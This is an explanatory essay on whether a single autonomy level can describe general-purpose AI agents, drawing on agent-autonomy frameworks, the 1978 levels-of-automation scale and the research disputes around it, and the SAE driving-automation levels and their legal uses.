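# Autonomy Levels for General-Purpose AI Agents: Can One Number Describe Them?

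## What an autonomy level says, and what a general-purpose agent does

An autonomy level is a number that describes how far a machine acts without human involvement. The best-known are the levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Since 2023, researchers and companies have drawn up similar scales for AI agents, which are programs that use AI models and can edit files, run code, send messages and in some cases spend money.

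If a vendor sells an agent as "Level 4", a buyer will want to know how much staff time it saves, a user when they need to be at the screen, and a regulator who answers for its mistakes. How much they can learn from the number depends first on which scale it comes from. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses Level 4 for an agent whose user acts as an approver and is involved only when the stakes are high. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses it for an agent that works towards a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving its individual actions, even irreversible ones. An agent about to pay a large bill would wait for its user's approval on the first scale, but on the second it would pay without asking if the payment was within its limits.

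Other scales differ more in what they mean by Level 4. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a Level 4 agent handles every task by itself in certain circumstances, and a person oversees it outside them. *Agentic AI moves beyond hype* (Goldman, 2025) describes Salesforce's model for business customers, in which Level 4 means agents from different organisations working together. In Addy Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), it means one engineer running many agents in parallel. A vendor could resolve this ambiguity by naming the scale it uses. The harder problem is that a general-purpose agent does many different things, and its owner may allow some of them freely and others only with approval.

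### How an agent works

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found some form of autonomy in all seven computer science definitions they compared, the oldest from 1995. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a simple working definition: an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A general-purpose agent can also take on many kinds of task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only agents that could change things on a computer, choose among tools, and make at least three tool calls on their own.

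A general-purpose agent works in a loop. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the software around the model passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs either text for the user or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a question for the user, or until it reaches a limit. An action is one step by which the agent reads or changes the world, usually a single tool call.

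Before executing a request, the software can apply a rule that determines whether to carry it out at once, refuse it, or hold it for approval. These rules are the agent's permissions, and they can differ from tool to tool. The approver can be another AI agent. Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval. An agent can also start other agents, known as sub-agents, and give each of them part of the job. Feng and colleagues therefore define an agent's "user" as whoever issues the request, human or AI. Under this definition, a main agent's approval of its sub-agents' actions counts as user involvement, even if no human has reviewed those actions.

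### Autonomy, capability and tools

Capability is what an agent is able to do, which is separate from autonomy. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, so Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as something developers can choose without changing the model or its tools. Zheng and colleagues compare such an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a signature first. They give each system two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows it to do. The first rating limits the second, so a system at the third capability level can get at most the third level of allowed autonomy. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and may choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign.

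An agent's autonomy is also separate from its range of tools. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. It has high autonomy but can do very little. An agent with many tools can do much more and still have low autonomy, if it constantly checks with its user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools and environment its developers give it.

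Usage data support the distinction between capability and autonomy. Anthropic studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, and found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, who used the same product, the share was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Some of the difference may reflect harder tasks or a gradual move away from the default settings, which require approval for each action. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Axios wrote in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model pushes agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. Such a release makes agents more capable, but it does not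 by itself change a customer's approval settings.

### An office agent with five kinds of action

Consider an agent in an ordinary office. It has access to a shared folder of files, a code shell (a window for running commands and scripts), an email account and a payment tool. Its user asks it to prepare the monthly budget report and send it to the team. On the way it comes across an overdue invoice that belongs in the month's costs. The office has set a separate permission for each kind of action:

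| Action | Tool | Can anyone undo it? | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the spending files | Files | Nothing to undo | Nobody |
| Edit the draft report | Files | Yes, from an earlier version | Nobody |
| Run a script that totals the spending | Code shell | Depends on the script | A reviewer model |
| Email the report to the team | Email | No | The user |
| Pay the overdue invoice | Payment tool | Only if the supplier returns the money | The manager who holds the budget |

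The reviewer model is a second AI model that approves or blocks an action in place of a person. The last two columns are easy to confuse. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), whether anyone can reverse an action depends on the action itself, while the need for approval is part of how someone designed the agent's autonomy. For example, if the office stopped requiring approval for small payments, those payments would be no easier to get back.

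Products mix permissions in a similar way. In a survey of products as of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that some command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands. Several browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, went ahead without such checks once a user had started it.

The actions that matter most are also rare. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The typical example was an email to a customer. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the sample overrepresents software work, which involves long runs of file edits, and Claude had access to only part of each customer's system. Still, the office agent fits the pattern. It sends one email and makes one payment among dozens of reads and edits,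 so a description of what it usually does would leave out both.

### What kind of number a level is

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what can meaningfully be done with their numbers. The numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on football players' shirts. An ordinal scale also ranks things. His example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder stone, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Adding and averaging make sense only when the steps are equal, as with degrees of temperature.

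Autonomy levels are at best ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose agent P has three kinds of action, at levels 1, 4 and 4, and agent Q has three, all at level 2. The averages are 3 and 2, so P seems more autonomous. If the scale's five levels are renamed 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, their order stays the same, but P's average becomes about 5.7 and Q's becomes 6. Q now seems more autonomous, though neither agent has changed. In *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), the statistician David Hand restated Stevens's rule that one should use only statistics whose conclusions hold when one legitimate set of labels replaces another. The median meets this test (4 against 2 becomes 8 against 6), and so does the highest level, but neither would show that P has one kind of action under tight control.

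Statisticians have never fully accepted this rule. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that people who apply it ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, and said the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Anthropic, for example, had Claude score the autonomy of tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions, cautioning that they are for comparison and are not precise measurements. Those averages may well be useful, because Claude applied the same rough scale throughout. Stevens's concession does not help with levels defined in words, such as "collaborator" and "approver". Nobody has said how far apart those are, so an average has no distances to approximate.

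Even a ranking requires all the levels to measure the same thing. Osmani argues that the usual ladder for coding agents combines two questions, how much a person lets a single agent do on its own and how well that person coordinates many agents. His own Level 3 is one agent pursuing a goal until it meets a set condition, and his Level 4 is several agents working side by side. An engineer who runs six agents but approves every command ranks high on coordination and low on autonomy, so a single number would label that engineer's position more than rank it.

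### Four questions to put to a scale

Autonomy scales differ in what they classify, whether their levels come from design or from measurement, what they leave out, and what decisions depend on the level.

The unit of classification is whatever receives the level, which may be a product, a feature, a task or a kind of action. SAE International rates the driving feature in use at the moment, not the car. Zheng and colleagues rate a whole application together with its surroundings. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, rates each task by how easily someone can check the result and undo a mistake. The choice of unit matters a lot for agents because a single product may cover much of a scale. Staufer and colleagues used the five levels of Feng and colleagues to rate OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at 2 to 4. They rated HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents,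 at 1 to 3 while a person is designing an agent and at 5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers.

A level may describe what a developer intended or what happens in use. Feng and colleagues use levels to describe the intention. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and demonstrations and ran no tests of their own. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without starting the agent, which saves the cost and risk of a live trial. Anthropic, by contrast, holds that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and arises from the model, the user and the product together, so it can be established only by observing the agent in use. Judging an agent by its design and observing it in use can give different results. If the office agent's user approves every email without reading it, the design still puts a person in control of each message,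 but an observer would find very little control.

An autonomy scale can leave out factors that may matter more to a buyer than those it includes, such as capability, the range of tools, the number of agents at work and whether anyone can reverse their actions. On a scale for autonomy alone, the unsupervised calculator and an agent that pays invoices unsupervised would share a level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from efficacy, by which they mean how much an agent can change and in what sort of environment. They also rate the complexity of its goals and the generality of its skills.

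People use autonomy levels for different purposes, so a wrong level matters more in some cases than in others. Staufer and colleagues required at least Level 2 for a product to enter their survey. Yoon uses the level to decide how much of a task to hand over, and ExxonMobil uses it in the review that determines how much supervision an application gets. In the discussion that Goldman reported, the Salesforce model helped executives describe how far their companies had come. The property company Zillow sounded to Goldman like Level 1 moving into Level 2, but no permission or safeguard depended on that rating, so an error of one level would matter little. In an ExxonMobil review, the same error could leave an agent unsupervised while it sends commands to a chemical process, which Zheng and colleagues give as their example of an irreversible action.

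## The ten-level scale of 1978 and the research that tested it

Engineers numbered levels of automation long before anyone applied them to AI agents. The best-known early scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms. These vehicles could work where diving was dangerous, but no computer of the time could run one unaided, so designers had to divide the work between a computer and an operator on the surface. The scale lists ten ways to do this. The table condenses the often-cited version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

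| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
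| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The most important step is from Level 5 to Level 6. If the person is away from the screen, the computer waits at Level 5 but goes ahead at Level 6. The lower levels differ mainly in how many options the person sees, and the levels from 7 up differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The order makes sense because each step leaves the person with less say or less information, but the step from 3 to 4 has little in common with the step from 8 to 9.

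Each level describes how a person and a computer handle one decision, but operating a machine involves many decisions. In the late 1970s, for example, researchers at MIT were building a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the arm on the nut and set a force limit. The computer then gave the nut half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was above the limit, the nut was still attached and the arm turned it again. No single level fits the whole arm, because the operator chose the nut without help, which is Level 1, while the computer decided after each pull whether to continue without asking, which is Level 7 or higher. No single level fits the office agent described earlier either, because it waits for the user's approval before emailing the team, which is Level 5, but reads files at Level 7 or above.

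### Four functions, each with its own level

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, divides the work involved in a decision into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation, one for each function. The 1978 scale mostly describes the third, choosing an action.

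Suppose a tool helps an air traffic controller keep aircraft apart. It collects radar positions and flight plans and highlights the relevant aircraft, so information acquisition is highly automated. It also projects each flight path several minutes ahead and warns the controller when two aircraft will pass too close, so analysis is highly automated too. The controller works out which aircraft should climb or turn without suggestions from the tool, so choice is manual. The controller then types the instruction and the tool transmits it to the cockpit, which is a low level of automation in carrying out the action. The profile is high, high, manual, low. Calling the tool "medium" would hide the fact that the controller makes every choice about where aircraft go. If a later version suggested a manoeuvre, only the level for choice would rise.

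The functions are largely independent. A computer could diagnose a patient by itself and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or the doctor could make the diagnosis and a computer could select the treatment. One overall level would not show which of these decisions the doctor makes.

### Do higher levels change how people perform?

Designers wanted levels to help them predict how a machine would affect the people who work with it, especially their workload and situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. An operator who loses it may struggle to take over when the automation fails.

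Endsley and Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The automation occasionally failed, and the researchers measured how well people recovered. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. After a failure, people whose computer had been doing this recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and increased situation awareness but improved performance only slightly.

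Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. This is a problem for any single ranking, because sharing the job sits between doing it by hand and automating it, but it did not produce middling results.

Fifteen years later, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. To do so, they had to rank the systems in each experiment from less to more automated. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a function or automated a later function at the same level. These rules cannot rank every pair. Suppose 0 stands for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high, so that the air traffic tool has the profile (2, 2, 0, 1). A version that also suggests manoeuvres, at (2, 2, 1, 1), is more automated. A tool that leaves the controller to spot conflicts but then narrows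 down the possible manoeuvres would be at (2, 0, 1, 1). It has less automation in analysis than the original tool but more in choice, so the rules cannot rank the two. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that ranking such a pair would require a scale with equal steps, and they doubted that anyone could build one. None of the 18 experiments included such a comparison.

They then measured whether the results rose or fell with automation, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of conditions in an experiment. If *C* pairs have the same order in automation and in results, and *D* pairs have opposite orders, then

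τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*A* × *R*),

where *A* is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *R* the number that differ in results. A value of +1 means that results always rose with automation, and −1 that they always fell. In an experiment with three conditions, if the two more automated ones tied and both beat manual control, tau would be 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. The averages were as follows:

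| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task after the automation failed | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as operators reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

So more automation went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The evidence is strongest for the routine benefit. The evidence on workload fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the evidence on situation awareness only just reached it. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Onnasch and colleagues ranked two conditions differently whenever the difference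 was statistically significant, so saving one second could count as much as saving ten.

The trade-off looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice, where the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. They rejected the simpler rule "use a medium level" because they found no level that brought the benefits without the drawbacks. For the office agent, their advice implies that automating the choice of which invoices to pay is more worrying than automating the list of overdue ones. But the −0.90 figure is weakly supported because, judging by the values for individual experiments, only two of the six measured recovery after a failure.

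Higher automation also did well in a setting closer to real work. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as the level rose, in normal running and during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Balfe et al. found that a middle level could bring much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost and with less complexity. These results do not contradict the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the automation rather than disruptions to the trains.

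### The dispute over realistic work

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to whether research on levels had kept up with the technology. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a critique by David Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment with Endsley. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and suggested that models of how individuals process information may not describe operators in complex systems, but he wanted to refine levels rather than abandon them. In a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) again proposed that researchers first describe how people respond to different levels and then build detailed design frameworks on those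 descriptions.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear plant simulators, thought refinement would not be enough. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they listed simulator studies of automation going back to 1997 and described their work as a road to disillusionment. Their main argument appeared in the special issue, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. They considered those four alongside a new experiment of their own, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full control-room simulator.

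The five experiments gave little support to the predictions. Routine performance improved with automation among airline pilots, got worse among military personnel who were not specialists in the task, and showed no relation to automation in the other three experiments. None of the four experiments that measured situation awareness found a loss. Among the nuclear operators, it rose as more of their procedures were automated, and the effect was large. The evidence against the predictions is weaker for what happens after a failure, because only one experiment, with air traffic controllers, measured it. It found no effect.

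Jamieson and Skraaning did accept that levels might predict performance in simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. This could matter for AI agents, because an office worker who has just begun to supervise one may have more in common with those students than with a licensed nuclear operator. However, none of these experiments tested anything like a general-purpose agent.

They also had evidence from industry. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2013 that several airlines had defined a simple ranking of automation levels for their pilots and later dropped it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and many of the possible combinations have no obvious order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. US military advisers had also recommended dropping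 numbered levels by then. At a workshop for petroleum engineers in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

When Jamieson and Skraaning helped plan highly automated nuclear plants, they encountered questions that levels did not address. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all. Another was whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with an agent. Companies that run several AI agents face similar choices, and knowing that each agent is at Level 4 would not settle them.

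### The case for keeping levels

Kaber favoured keeping levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Kaber also pointed to SAE International's adoption of levels for driving as a sign that they are useful, although Sheridan and Toshiyuki Inagaki have since criticised that scale's Level 3. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the framework more directly and argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

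Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that a model could be useful if it predicted poorly, especially in the design of dangerous plants. They also saw no reason to keep a faulty concept just because nobody had a replacement. Both sides have a point. A designer can use a list of levels to see the options between full manual control and full automation, and can use the four functions to make a separate decision about each. Neither use requires accurate predictions. But a designer who picks Level 5 over Level 6 expecting operators to recover better from a failure is relying on a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin for expert operators in complex plants.

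Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the design of the simulation and its measures limited what anyone could conclude from it. The dispute is hard to settle because expert operators are scarce, and an experiment with few participants can easily miss a real effect.

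By 2024 researchers were also debating what counts as a failure. In the experiments behind the meta-analysis, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Skraaning and Jamieson examined several airline accidents and found that automation failures in real work are much more complicated. The difference also matters for AI agents, because an agent that stops with an error message at least alerts its user, whereas one that misreads an invoice may keep working and pay the wrong amount.

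## The SAE levels of driving automation and their use in law

While psychologists argued over whether levels of automation predict how people perform, the car industry adopted levels simply as a shared vocabulary. SAE International, an association of engineers, published the first edition of its standard J3016 in January 2014. It took most of the levels from a 2013 report by BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, and added one for full automation. The current edition dates from April 2021 and is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two organizations began work on a successor in August 2023, but it is still a committee draft.

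Companies use J3016 voluntarily, and it sets no requirements for cars. Much of its influence comes from governments' use of it. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking said this made J3016 the de facto global standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, argues for J3016 as a common language. The standard first helped engineers share what they were learning about the technology, and later editions added terms for people's roles.

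### Five questions that sort a driving feature

J3016 depends on three definitions. The first, the dynamic driving task, is everything a driver does from moment to moment on the road: steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on set roads and only by day.

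Fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. A person can take over the driving, or either the person or the system can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Five questions then give the level:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
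3. Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited ODD? If so, it is Level 4, and if not, Level 5.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
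| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | User, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment rather than "on a sustained basis." Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0 because it holds a speed without reacting to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is Level 1.

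The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time, even when the car is steering. At Level 3 the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must respond to the system's alerts. SAE compares noticing an alert to noticing a ringing telephone without having listened for it. The user must also react to obvious vehicle faults, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert.

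When a Level 3 feature for traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it asks the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then steers around the crash. If a Level 4 taxi develops a fault in a city centre, it switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help without needing the passenger to do anything.

### What a level applies to, and who assigns it

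SAE rates the feature in use, not the car. A single car may have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. On one trip, its owner could use all four and drive part of the way at Level 0. A buyer told that this is a Level 4 car might expect to be able to sleep on the motorway, but the car can operate without a driver only in a car park.

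The manufacturer assigns the level, which expresses how it intends the person and the system to share the driving. For this reason, SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the user is still the fallback-ready user. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one road. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

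Classifying by intent lets a manufacturer assign the level before the car is on the road, and gives the user a role that does not change with the car's performance from day to day. The drawback is that the level does not show how well the feature drives. SAE accepts this and warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it fails to meet the definition of a particular level.

SAE also calls the levels nominal, not ordinal, and rules out fractions such as 2.5. A Level 3 feature that can stop itself safely in most situations is not a "partial Level 4", because its user must still be ready to respond in the rest. The ban on fractions makes sense, since a user is either obliged to respond or not. SAE is also right that a higher level is not better, more sophisticated or later to reach the market, and in that sense the levels are nominal. But each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the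 system another part of the work, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels". In Stevens's terms, the levels are therefore ordinal as a measure of how much of the driving the system does.

Except at Levels 0 and 5, SAE also requires a description to give both the level and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. It does so because who does the driving and the conditions in which they do it are separate matters, which SAE acknowledges its scale merges for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but they are easier to build than a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather. Without the ODD, the shuttle would look like the greater achievement. Scales for AI agents modelled on J3016 tend to copy its numbers and omit these qualifications.

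### The dispute over the Level 3 handover

Level 3 has drawn the most criticism, because it relies on someone who has stopped paying attention to the road. Toshiyuki Inagaki described the problem in his lecture slides *何のための自動運転？ 誰のための自動運転？* ("Automated driving for what, and for whom?", 2018). If a car gives ten seconds' warning at 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres before the handover. In that time the user has to notice the request, understand the traffic and take control. Inagaki also doubted that people could concentrate on work or relax if they had to be ready for a request at any moment.

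With Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of 1978, Inagaki compared ways to design the request. In the basic design, the car asks the user to take over within a set time and then switches its automation off, whether or not anyone has responded. In the alternative, the automation stays on until the user has taken control, and if nobody does, it tries to bring the car to a safe stop. Let *p* be the probability that the user responds in time, *a* the benefit if they do, *b* the benefit if the car stops itself, and *c* the cost if nobody is controlling it. The expected values are

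basic design: *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*

alternative: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The alternative scores higher by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*). For example, if users respond 95% of the time and *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 100, the basic design scores −4.05 and the alternative 0.975. A third design, in which users can refuse the handover, scores between the two because a sleeping user cannot refuse.

The calculation assumes that users respond equally often in both designs. They might respond less often if they knew the car could manage without them, but with these figures the alternative would be better even if nobody ever responded. The calculation also assumes that the car can stop itself safely. This assumption is more open to objection, because Level 3 exists partly for systems that cannot always do so.

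Inagaki concluded that Level 3, as SAE defined it in 2016, was not a sensible goal. The better design was a system that could ask for help and carry on if none came. It did not fit Level 3, where the user performs the fallback, or Level 4, where the system does not rely on a response from anyone. The 2014 edition had allowed this design at Level 4, so in Inagaki's view the 2016 edition had lost a level.

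The 2021 revision was meant to clarify the boundary, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Under the current text, a Level 3 feature may stop the car safely in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder, as long as it is not guaranteed to do so in all of them. The car may also have a "failure mitigation strategy" for when the user ignores a request, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE treats this as a function of the vehicle and does not count it when defining the levels. Two Level 3 cars can therefore behave very differently when their users do not respond, and a buyer cannot tell them apart by the number.

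### Categories based on the driver's job

The engineer Philip Koopman thinks the levels give ordinary drivers the wrong information. Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, proposed four categories for everyday use, based on what the person has to do:

| Category | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety matters |
|---|---|---|---|
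| Assistive | Human | Human | Human |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |

J3016 does not cover other safety tasks, such as buckling children into their seats, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. Somebody still has to do these in a taxi with no driver. A fifth category, road testing, is for immature systems supervised by a specially trained safety driver. The categories also roughly indicate who is liable. In supervised driving, for example, the human is responsible unless the vehicle does something that no reasonable driver could have corrected in time.

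Koopman offers the categories for public discussion and leaves SAE's levels to engineers. The two schemes differ on Level 3, for example. Koopman places it under "supervised", arguing that its user must monitor the car and be ready to take over without notice. Under J3016, a Level 3 user need not supervise and must act without notice only when the vehicle has an evident fault. A driver who followed Koopman's table would be safer but would get little benefit from a Level 3 feature.

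Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, reviewed the wider criticism and held a workshop with seven experts. They found that people read the levels as a ranking regardless of the standard's wording, and that some suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, a category SAE does not recognise. The owner's manuals they examined for six systems, including those of Tesla, Ford and BMW, used brand names instead of levels. In a survey they cite, conducted before the first Level 3 car went on sale in Europe, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. The survey shows that the public was confused, but not that the levels caused the confusion. Names may have confused people more, since an earlier study found the word "pilot" in the names of Level 2 functions on four out of ten cars.

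Kim and colleagues recommend describing a system's abilities and ODD separately from the human's responsibilities, and using words instead of numbers for the public. They concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise, and one of their own examples may illustrate the difficulty. They list lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but J3016 excludes systems of that name because they intervene only for a moment.

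### Tesla and the incentive to choose Level 2

Because manufacturers assign the level and some rules depend on it, a company can gain by choosing a low one. Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, changes lanes, stops at traffic lights and turns at junctions. Tesla classes it as Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road throughout. In 2020, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was looking into an early version for city streets, a Tesla lawyer told the DMV that even the final release would be Level 2. Companies that test Level 3 to 5 systems in California need a permit and trained test drivers, and they have had to report how often those drivers take over. Tesla's customers tried early versions of the feature without meeting any of these requirements.

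J3016 supports both sides of the argument about this label. Levels follow design intent, and Tesla tells its customers to supervise, which suggests Level 2. But a prototype meant for Level 4 does not become Level 2 because someone is supervising it, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised for years that customers' cars would eventually drive themselves unsupervised. The answer depends on which statement of intent one accepts, and SAE itself says no test could settle it. Koopman considers the driver's task instead of intent, and argues that ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise a car that turns at intersections, so such a car is probably a test vehicle.

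Similar cars can fall into different level categories depending on the human's role. Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with Model Y cars much like those that customers own, running a version of the same software, but with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla reports crashes in this service to the federal government in the category for Levels 3 to 5, while a crash in a similar car supervised by a customer goes into the Level 2 category.

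Classifying its systems as Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise, has not protected Tesla from other legal claims. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the company 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, although the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, which contested the verdict. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly. The DMV put a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence on hold to give the company time to change its marketing, and announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so.

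### Legal duties that depend on a level

SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", but some regulators have written them into their rules. Others have written rules about who must respond when the automation needs help. The main examples divide as follows:

| Rule | What the duty depends on | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crash reporting | Level 2, or Levels 3 to 5 | Manufacturer or operator |
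| California driverless testing permit | Level 4 or 5 | Company testing the car |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | A driver who must answer requests to take over | Manufacturer, in designing the system |
| German Road Traffic Act | Whether a driver must be ready to take over | Driver, or owner and technical supervisor |
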